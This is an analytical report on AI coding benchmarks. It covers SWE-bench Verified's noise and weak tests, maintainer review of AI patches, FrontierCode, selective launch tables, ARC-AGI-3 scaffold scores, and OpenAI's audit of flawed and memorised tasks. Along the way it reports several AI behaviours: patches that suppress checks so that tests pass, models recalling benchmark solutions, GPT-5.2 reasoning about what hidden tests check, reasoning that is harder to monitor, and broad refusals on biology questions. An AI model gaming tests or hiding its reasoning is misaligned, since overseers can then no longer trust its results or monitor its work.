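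The effect of computing effort on the score is harder to isolate. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, each attempt may use up to 2 million tokens, or word fragments, not counting repeated text that the system has stored. Models rarely reach that limit unless they are stuck in a loop. In February 2026 Epoch overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and scores improved significantly. The models hadn't changed, but there is no way to tell how much each part of the overhaul contributed.

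Developers don't all use the same number of tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because the remaining tasks didn't run reliably on their computers. Epoch uses 484. Leaving out the other 16 probably has a negligible effect on scores. Epoch calculated that GPT-5 Mini's published score of 59.9 percent would become 59.8 percent without them. The most it could raise a score is 3.2 points, if the model would have failed all 16.

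Epoch also blocks internet access and deletes any project history that came after the issue, since a model could otherwise look up the human fix. It tells the model not to edit the tests. A model that sensibly renamed a function and updated the tests to match would fail, because the hidden tests still use the old name.

Some of these differences disappear if one tester runs every model the same way. The SWE-bench website has a "Bash Only" leaderboard for this purpose. Its main leaderboard accepts any combination of model and scaffold.

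### How large a lead has to be

Even under identical conditions, 500 tasks give only an approximate measure of a model's ability. Treat them as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar tasks, and suppose that a model solves 80 percent. The standard error of the score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or about 3.5 points, so the model's success rate on the larger supply of tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5 to 83.5 percent. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because tasks from the same project resemble each other and nearly half of the tasks here come from Django.

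Competing systems often score closer together than that. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists the top five systems on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025, with scores of 78.8, 77.4, 76.8, 76.8 and 76.4 percent. These scores span 2.4 points, or 12 tasks.

Because both systems attempted the same tasks, a comparison should also look at the tasks that only one of them solved, not just at whether their ranges overlap. The first system led the second by seven tasks. If their results differed on 61 tasks, the leader solved 34 of those and the runner-up solved the other 27, which could easily happen by chance. The lead would be convincing only if their results differed on about ten tasks or fewer. Readers can't check this from launch tables, which give only total scores. Without that check, a lead of one or two points on SWE-bench Verified is very weak evidence that the leader is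 better.

### Do the tests catch wrong patches?

A patch can pass the hidden tests and still be wrong, because programmers wrote those tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, not to catch every bad fix someone else might submit. Some tests are too strict for the same reason. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests in a pull request check a specific change and don't set a general standard for solving the problem.

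Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, a weakness that is easy to fix. When they ran all of the project's tests on the patches of three leading systems, 7.8 percent of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed.

They then used a language model to write tests on which a submitted patch and the gold patch would behave differently. The model succeeded for 29.6 percent of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 percent of them certainly incorrect. One was meant to fix a bug in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, which wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point in a certain mode. The patch removed the error message by switching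 off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, so SymPy would also accept points that really did have them. The researchers estimate that weak testing had inflated the three systems' scores by 6.2 points.

Yu and colleagues searched harder for weak tests. They first had GPT-5 write tests for lines of code that the fix affects but the old tests never reach. Then they had it write deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 percent) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top thirty systems. The leading system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and the system dropped to fifth place.

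One of their examples comes from Django, which had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password. Twenty-five patches passed that test but would fail on a numeric password, because they didn't convert it to text. The defect is real but small, and it's debatable whether a programmer who read only the issue should have foreseen it.

That doubt applies to the whole method, since the new tests use the gold patch as the standard for correct behaviour. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests required some detail of the human fix that other good fixes might lack. The 19.8 percent figure already includes corrections to these tests. Without the 53 tasks, 1,683 patches still fail, or about 15 percent. The team also examined 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

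Other estimates differ widely. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that its added tests exposed 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7 percent) as wrong. But when Yu and colleagues applied the *UTBoost* tests to their own collection, only 105 of 11,041 patches failed, or about 1 percent. Each method finds only the mistakes that its own tests trigger, so a low figure doesn't show that the remaining patches are correct. Given the results from the projects' own tests and from Yu and colleagues, between 8 and 20 percent of passing patches are probably wrong in some way. The 8 percent figure is firmer because it comes from tests that the projects' developers wrote.

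A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark on which the best system had solved only 45.9 percent of all tasks. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Correct code can still be badly written. In one of the original SWE-bench tasks, a scikit-learn function crashed when given true-or-false values. Claude 2 wrote a new helper function to convert them to numbers, and its patch passed every test. The human programmer instead used an option that the existing code already offered. A project that accepts many patches like Claude 2's accumulates duplicate code that somebody has to maintain.

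METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this kind of problem matters ("PRs" are pull requests, and "main" is the official version of the code). METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks and decided whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch.

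The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other, and sometimes with past decisions, so expecting a model to reach 100 percent would be unfair. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34 percent of tasks, its adjusted score is 50 percent.

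After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 points lower than the test scores on average (standard error 2.7 points). METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The maintainers' complaints ranged from poor style to broken code elsewhere in the project, and some patches didn't solve the problem at all. The acceptance rate barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems. GPT-5 wrote noticeably lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

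METR also expressed the gap in terms of time, by estimating how long a task would have to take a human before a model's chance of success fell to 50 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant approval by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

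Several features of the study could have made the models look worse than they are. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR says better prompting might fix many of the problems. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, which were already part of their projects. The 68 percent baseline is uncertain too, because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be from 55 to 81 percent, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally object to, and this favoured the models.

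The study supports the conclusion that a score of 60 percent on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60 percent of a project's issues without further help. It doesn't show that current models have the same problem to the same degree, because the newest model it covers is from September 2025. METR found weak signs that test scores were rising faster than acceptance rates, but the trend disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best of their time.

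### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark based on the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than twenty maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task.

Some criteria are "blockers", faults that would make a maintainer refuse the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the criteria it meets, with more weight on the important ones. Ordinary software tests check whether the code works. Other checks are new:

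- The model has to write its own tests, which must fail on the original, broken code. If they pass there, they don't detect the bug.
- A scope check rejects patches that touch files they have no reason to change.
- A language model reads the patch and judges its style and design against the maintainer's written description.
- Where good solutions could use different names or error messages, a language model adapts the tests to fit the patch.

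One task is to write a function called LOG_WARNING that prints all of a program's warnings, replacing scattered lines of code that print them directly. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, but if somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. SWE-bench's method cannot detect such a fault, because the program currently behaves correctly. However, another maintainer might have accepted the patch and asked for a small correction, and METR's 68 percent suggests that such disagreements are common.

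Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in June 2026, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced a harder version. Compared with version 1.1, it draws on 55 percent more projects, has 43 percent more blockers per task, and has reference solutions that change 89 percent more lines. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the model should fix both.

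| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Version 2.0 separates the models much better than version 1.1. On version 1.1, all six models score within 8 points of each other. The main score comes from 100 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, so the sampling error can be as large as 10 points either way. On version 2.0, the top two are 14 points ahead of the next model.

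FrontierCode scores also depend on the scaffold. Epoch AI notes that models ran with different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, and that each model's score comes from the reasoning effort level that worked best for it.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells coding agents, competes with some of the companies whose models it grades, and benefits if customers believe that passing tests isn't enough. Its own model, SWE-2, came third in the table on version 1.1 and last on version 2.0, so the new benchmark wasn't built to flatter it. Outsiders can check little else, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent developers from training on them. By contrast, anyone can download SWE-bench Verified and look for mistakes, which is how researchers found its weak tests.

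## Why do developers publish these scores?

Developers publish benchmark scores to persuade customers and the press that a new model is better than its predecessor and its rivals. That motive alone doesn't explain why competing companies spent years reporting the same few tests, or why they later dropped them.

### Launch tables from GPT-4 to Gemini 4

Six launch tables, from the developers' own announcements and technical reports, show how MMLU gave way to SWE-bench Verified and how both then disappeared:

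| Release | MMLU | SWE-bench Verified | Coding tests in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86.4% | did not exist yet | HumanEval |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 90.0% | did not exist yet | HumanEval, Natural2Code (Google's own) |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 86.8% | did not exist yet | HumanEval |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | only MMMLU, 90.8% | 80.9% | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
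| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | absent | absent | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, an index, an internal test |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | absent | absent | Terminal-Bench 4.0, SWE-sweep, FrontierSWE 2 |

At first the companies reported mostly the same benchmarks. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with other models on seven academic benchmarks, and Anthropic's ten-row table for Claude 3 included six of them a year later. Anthropic began reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in October 2024, two months after OpenAI released the benchmark, with 49 percent for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It later put the benchmark in the top row of its table for Claude Opus 4.5.

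OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, while Google's published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro still included one, 80.6 percent according to the news site Claw Times. In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 gave 95.0 percent, a figure that the trade magazine R&D World (2026) reprinted. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a news report on the same release, covers SWE-bench Pro and FrontierCode but doesn't mention SWE-bench Verified.

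Since then, the developers' tables have become less alike. Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 4 Carbon has 17 rows. Only five use the same version of the same benchmark as a row in OpenAI's 40-row table for GPT-6 Astra, which came out less than two months earlier. Three more use a different version of a benchmark in OpenAI's table. Many of the new rows test longer tasks, such as operating a desktop computer or automating office work.

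Announcements also put more weight on finished work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with a list of things the models did before release, including formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with how much more customers can get done within the same usage limits.

### Why these tests and not others?

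A program can grade both MMLU and SWE-bench, so a developer can test every trial version of a model without hiring anyone to read the answers. Running the tests is often expensive, though. Artificial Analysis reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that the model produced 275 million output tokens on the firm's Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. At the list price of $40 per million tokens, the output alone would cost $11,000.

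But most benchmarks with automatic grading never became famous. MMLU and SWE-bench also gave developers a score that could rise for years. The coding company CodingFleet traces Claude's scores on SWE-bench Verified from 33.4 to 93.9 percent over successive releases. A test is best suited to showing such gains if models start near the bottom, as Claude 2 did on the original SWE-bench. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started even lower. The blogger ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent in the spring of 2026.

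Developers eventually drop tests from their tables when scores have little room left to improve, but they keep some long after the results have stopped being informative. In September, OpenAI still reported GPQA Diamond scores for six models, all between 92.6 and 96.0 percent.

Developers probably keep such rows in their tables out of habit, and the way they fill in their rivals' columns strengthens the habit. For the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic took competitors' figures from the competitors' own published cards and didn't rerun the tests, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card. A developer that works this way can fill in a rival's cell only if the rival ran the same test, so it has a reason to run whatever the others run. When one company stops running a test, the others can no longer compare their scores with its score. In R&D World's table, the cell for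 GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified reads "NA".

Commercial interest is the most likely reason that coding benchmarks overtook academic exams. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, and bug-fixing benchmarks test work close to what those products do. Some newer benchmarks come from companies that build products on the models. Cognition, which made FrontierCode, was adding Astra to its coding agent on launch day, and OpenAI's announcement quotes a Cognition executive praising the model. The announcement also quotes the head of applied research at Harvey, a legal software company. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that two months later OpenAI cited a legal benchmark bearing Harvey's name. Such companies know what their customers need, which should make their tests realistic, but they also do business with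 the developers whose models they grade.

Buyers use the scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had become a routine factor in companies' choice of model. He also says SWE-bench Verified scores appear regularly in sales presentations and executive briefings.

Automatically graded tasks are useful for training as well as publicity. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. A program that can grade a benchmark answer can also assign that reward. In 2025, DeepSeek described using this method for its R1 model, with rewards for maths answers that matched a known result and for code that passed tests. The same year, members of the SWE-bench team published SWE-smith, a collection of about 50,000 training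 tasks in much the same format as SWE-bench. Developers therefore have good reason to improve their models at the kind of work these benchmarks measure, even if they don't train on the benchmarks themselves.

No developer has published a record of why it chose the benchmarks it reports, so all of this evidence is circumstantial. Automatic grading and the value of coding together best explain the shift from exams to bug fixing. The need to match rivals better explains how long developers kept reporting each test. The latest tables overlap little, which suggests that this need has weakened.

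### Tests that only the company can see

Companies now report scores on tests they haven't published, as Google did in 2023 with Natural2Code, a private set of programming exercises. Ganhotra gives three examples from 2026. OpenAI reported 73.1 percent for GPT-5.5 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't describe how it had built or checked the test. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its predecessor on an internal coding evaluation. Cursor, which sells a code editor, led an announcement with scores on its own CursorBench.

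In the GPT-6 Astra table, eight of the forty rows are labeled "internal". Four are about capabilities such as design and data science, and four are about alignment.

A company can have a good reason to keep a test private, as OpenAI's cybersecurity work shows. Astra scored 100 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the models might have learned about old flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 flaws found in the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39.0 percent and Sol's to 5.5 percent. Contamination may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI says that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, and that Sol reached 11.5 percent when it hit fewer step limits. Still, anyone relying on the public test would have badly overestimated how well either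 model handles recent flaws. But secrecy also hides bad questions, and the audits of MMLU and SWE-bench suggest that tests usually contain some.

### Choosing the tests, the rivals and the settings

A launch table can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of beating the other on any given benchmark. The developer of one model runs ten benchmarks and publishes five. About 62 percent of the time, its model will lead on at least five of the ten, and the developer can then publish a table in which its model wins every row.

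Readers can't tell how often this happens, because they can't see which tests a developer ran but didn't report. Occasionally they can spot a gap. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* points out that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work. The omission doesn't show that the result was bad, or even that OpenAI ran the test.

The Astra table contains a clearer sign of selection. Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all 38 rows that have scores for both. Further up the page, OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in its own tests, but the table has no row for this result. OpenAI was open about the problem, yet a reader who looked only at the table would conclude that the new model was better than the old one in every respect.

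The choice of rival models also matters. In March 2024 Anthropic compared Claude 3 with the original GPT-4, whose scores were a year old, and mentioned in a footnote that others had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo.

Developers have the most freedom in choosing settings. For Fable 5, Anthropic generally used maximum effort and averaged five trials, according to Digital Applied. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, so a lucky run can raise the published score. The gain can be small. On ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's preferred scaffold, Astra scored 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent two levels lower, and OpenAI published the 99.9.

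The instructions a developer gives a model are also test settings. For FrontierCode, OpenAI told Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says the message resembles one in its Codex product and that it didn't optimise the wording for the test. Claude Fable 5 still finished 0.2 points ahead of Astra on the main score.

### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The Brazilian technology site TecStudio put the figure in the headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The model achieved this score with the adapted scaffold, which preserves its private reasoning between requests. It scored 70.3 percent with the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*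 (2026).

Both scores are correct. ARC Prize explains that the standard scaffold compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed for it. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent with the standard scaffold, depending on effort, and between 96.7 and 99.9 percent with the adapted one. Astra's standard score may therefore depend heavily on how well it takes notes. OpenAI fairly points out that customers don't use the model with the standard scaffold. ARC Prize answers that a truly general system should be able to cope with the standard conditions, and that companies can't be compared without a common interface.

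OpenAI's September table puts scores from the two scaffolds in the same row, with Astra at 99.9 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 percent. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, called this "extremely misleading" and quoted a note from OpenAI estimating that Sol would score about 30 percent with the adapted scaffold. Opus 5 would presumably have scored higher with a similar scaffold too. Astra would have led by a wide margin with either scaffold, so OpenAI didn't need to mix the scores to show that Astra was ahead.

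Journalists handled the two scores differently. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) put the standard score first in the headline and added that the adapted result was nearly perfect, which seems right. The headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far. If the same scaffold would have taken Sol only to about 30 percent, most of the increase to 99.9 percent came from the better model.

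By November, the choice of scaffold affected which model was ahead. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard scaffold, almost 9 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing that 79 with OpenAI's 100 from the adapted scaffold reverses the models' order under the only conditions they shared. The adapted score has also stopped showing progress. Between September and November, OpenAI's result rose by 0.1 points with the adapted scaffold and by 7.6 points with the standard one.

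### What outside testers correct

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run benchmarks themselves, which takes several of these choices away from the developer. They choose the tests before they know how a particular model will do, apply the same procedure to every company, and publish the results whichever model scores highest. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but Astra ranked behind three Claude models on the Artificial Analysis index.

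The size of a lead can also change when an outside group runs the test. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, by 2.1 points in OpenAI's table and by 7.1 points in Google's, which uses figures from Artificial Analysis. On a related science test, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent in Anthropic's run, according to the software company Vellum, and 43.3 percent in the Artificial Analysis figures. The standard error of Anthropic's scores is around 4 points, so chance could explain part of that gap but probably not all of it.

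Sometimes outside results support the developer. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it first on one of the firm's two main science tests and second to Fable 5.2 on the other.

Outside testers still have to reach a model through the developer's service, and they may not get the model they asked for. The Fable models refuse many questions about biology and cybersecurity, and a weaker Claude model answers instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the testing firm Vals AI, shows how much the scoring of such answers can matter. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without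 its source code, weaker models helped with 195 of 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 22.9 percent if those answers counted and 10.7 percent if they were treated as failures. On the firm's overall index, the difference was only 1 point.

Both ways of counting are defensible, since one measures what a customer receives and the other measures what Fable does on its own. Artificial Analysis labels its leading score, 65 for Fable 5.2, as a result with "Default Fallback", so it is strictly the score of a combination of models.

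Whoever compiles an independent index also has to choose its tests, and that choice can decide the ranking. On version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, which OpenAI reported in September, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 61.2. On version 5.0, which Google reported in October, Astra led by 57 to 49. The models were the same, so the reversal must come from the new selection of tests or from how Artificial Analysis ran and scored them.

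Having someone else rerun a benchmark does not correct a wrong answer key or remove the advantage of a model that saw the questions in training. Evaluators may also have financial ties to developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, and has exclusive access to part of it, as Vellum notes in a review of the Astra table.

### The case for shared benchmarks

The best reason for a developer to report public benchmarks, despite all these problems, is that outsiders can catch mistakes and tricks only in tests that they can run or inspect. They can't do this with the developer's private tests, even though those are newer and closer to its customers' work. Researchers found the faulty virology questions in MMLU and the weak tests in SWE-bench because anyone could download both benchmarks. ARC Prize could publish a score of 62.7 percent next to OpenAI's 99.9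 percent because it owned the test and had a standard way to run it. Outsiders can't check the 63.9 percent that Astra scored on OpenAI's "Internal Database Migration Tasks" in the same way.

A benchmark can be shared without being fully public. ARC Prize scores models on a set of games that it doesn't release openly, which limits contamination while someone other than the model's developer still runs the test.

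Ganhotra proposes that every published coding score come with an audit trail. This would include details of how people reviewed the tasks, which unstated requirements the tests impose, and what the publisher did about leaks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. He would hold companies' internal tests to the same standard. A company could meet most of this standard without releasing the questions, although readers would still have to trust the company's audit.

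## Why did OpenAI stop reporting SWE-bench Verified?

OpenAI stopped in February 2026 because it no longer believed that a higher score meant a model was better at coding. Many of the tasks that models still failed had tests that rejected correct patches, and some of the solutions were in the models' training data. OpenAI reported both findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and asked other developers to stop reporting the benchmark too. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July after finding similar faults there.

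### The February 2026 audit

Over the previous six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown. It ran o3, one of its older models, 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently. When one of them reported a fault, another team checked it.

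The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4 percent. In 49 tasks (35.5 percent) the tests were too narrow, requiring some detail of the human fix that the issue didn't mention. In 26 (18.8 percent) they were too wide, checking for features the issue hadn't asked for. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

One example of a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer's fix included a new function called get_annotation. The hidden tests load that function by name, so they crash before checking anything if the model has given its function a different name. The task passed both the original SWE-bench filter, which was meant to remove tasks like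 this one, and a review by three developers in 2024.

One example of a wide test involves SymPy's function nthroot_mod, which finds the whole numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that it missed *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For instance, 0⁵ and 17² both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17, so 0 belongs in the answer. The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues and made the function work when *p* isn't prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the model is given only the one about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

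In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with two OpenAI researchers, Olivia Watkins gives a reason the first review missed such faults. An unfair test is much easier to spot when you can compare it with a capable model's best attempt, and in 2024 there were few good attempts.

The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with. The podcast's written introduction says that more than 60 percent of the remaining problems are "unsolvable", which is also too strong, because OpenAI calls the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible". The other 362 tasks can't be impossible, because o3 solved them reliably. Their tests may still be too easy to pass, but OpenAI wasn't looking for that fault in this audit.

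### What the models remembered

OpenAI's researchers first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks they considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new setting called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 correctly wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1, then included the setting because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

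To see how common contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized about the task, and could change its approach after each reply. A separate judge model rated each reply for signs of contamination, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much of the answer. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

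All three models reproduced something, but the published examples aren't equally convincing:

- Gemini received only a task's identification number and a request for the text. It reproduced details of the issue, about usernames that could end in an invisible line break, and the exact correction.
- GPT-5.2 received the number and part of a sentence saying that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It produced the two added lines of the gold patch, including a check for a missing password. A good programmer could have guessed the username check from the hint, but the password check is harder to guess.
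- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy word for word. The human fix had deleted those lines, so they were in Astropy before the fix. This shows that Opus had read Astropy's code, but it is weak evidence that Opus had seen the solution.

The method can show that a model has seen a particular task, but not how many points this adds to its score. A model may recall a patch under 15 turns of questioning but never use it when asked to fix the bug. OpenAI also chose models that don't reason at length before answering, and it acknowledges that the three probably differ in ability, so the method is a poor way to compare companies.

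Other coding benchmarks have had the same problem. Ganhotra cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan's 2024 study of HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. Models did better on the exercises most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, by 32 to 62.5 percent.

### A ceiling of 83.6 percent

Suppose a model solves every sound task in SWE-bench Verified and fails all 82 that OpenAI found to be flawed. Its score would be

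(500 − 82)/500 = 83.6 percent.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, each averaged over five trials. At 95 percent, Fable 5 failed an average of 25 tasks per trial. Even if all 25 were among the 82 flawed tasks, it passed at least 57 flawed tasks in an average trial. For Mythos 5, the minimum is about 60.

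This doesn't prove that either model remembered 57 solutions, because a flawed task can be hard without being impossible. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve, so o3 may have sometimes passed some of the flawed ones. A model that is good at imitating a project's style might well name a new function get_annotation, and a thorough one might fix related faults in nthroot_mod without being told to.

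OpenAI's engineers may also have been too strict. According to Latent Space, the original SWE-bench's creators put the realistic ceiling of SWE-bench Verified at 87 to 95 percent. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were faulty, which implies a ceiling of 90 to 95 percent. Fable 5's score is at the top of both ranges, so memorization probably helped, but nobody knows how much.

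Anthropic tried to measure this for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9 percent. According to that model's system card, a Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that it came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which any tested model's patch looked memorized, and rescored the rest. At its main setting, this removed 8 to 15 percent of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions.

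Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the three versions, so most of its 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified remained. Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, though it found signs of memorisation in all three. In one case the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the human-written solution and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

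This is good evidence that newer Claude models are better at fixing bugs. It is less helpful on OpenAI's main complaint, because the screen mainly detects copied code and comments. It could miss a model that had memorized only the name get_annotation and wrote the rest itself. Anthropic also screened only Claude models, so the screen doesn't show whether Claude's lead over other companies' models is due to memorization.

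Even on the 418 tasks outside OpenAI's list, a better model has very little room to score higher. Fable 5 solved between 94 and 100 percent of those tasks, depending on how many of its 25 failures were among them.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder to memorise. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects, in three groups:

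- 731 public tasks that anyone can download
- 858 held-out tasks, from different open-source projects, which Scale AI keeps private so that it can later check whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones
- 276 commercial tasks from the private code of 18 start-ups, which sold Scale AI access to it

All the open-source projects have "copyleft" licences, which let anyone use the code but require people who distribute software built on it to share their own code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected the licences to discourage AI companies from training on the projects, but the deterrent is only legal, as the code is still on the public internet.

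The tasks are also larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, with an average gold patch that changes 107 lines in four files. No project supplies more than about a hundred tasks. To make the tests fair, people rewrote each description and added a list of requirements and the names of any functions the tests would call. With such a list, models would have known to write a function called get_annotation.

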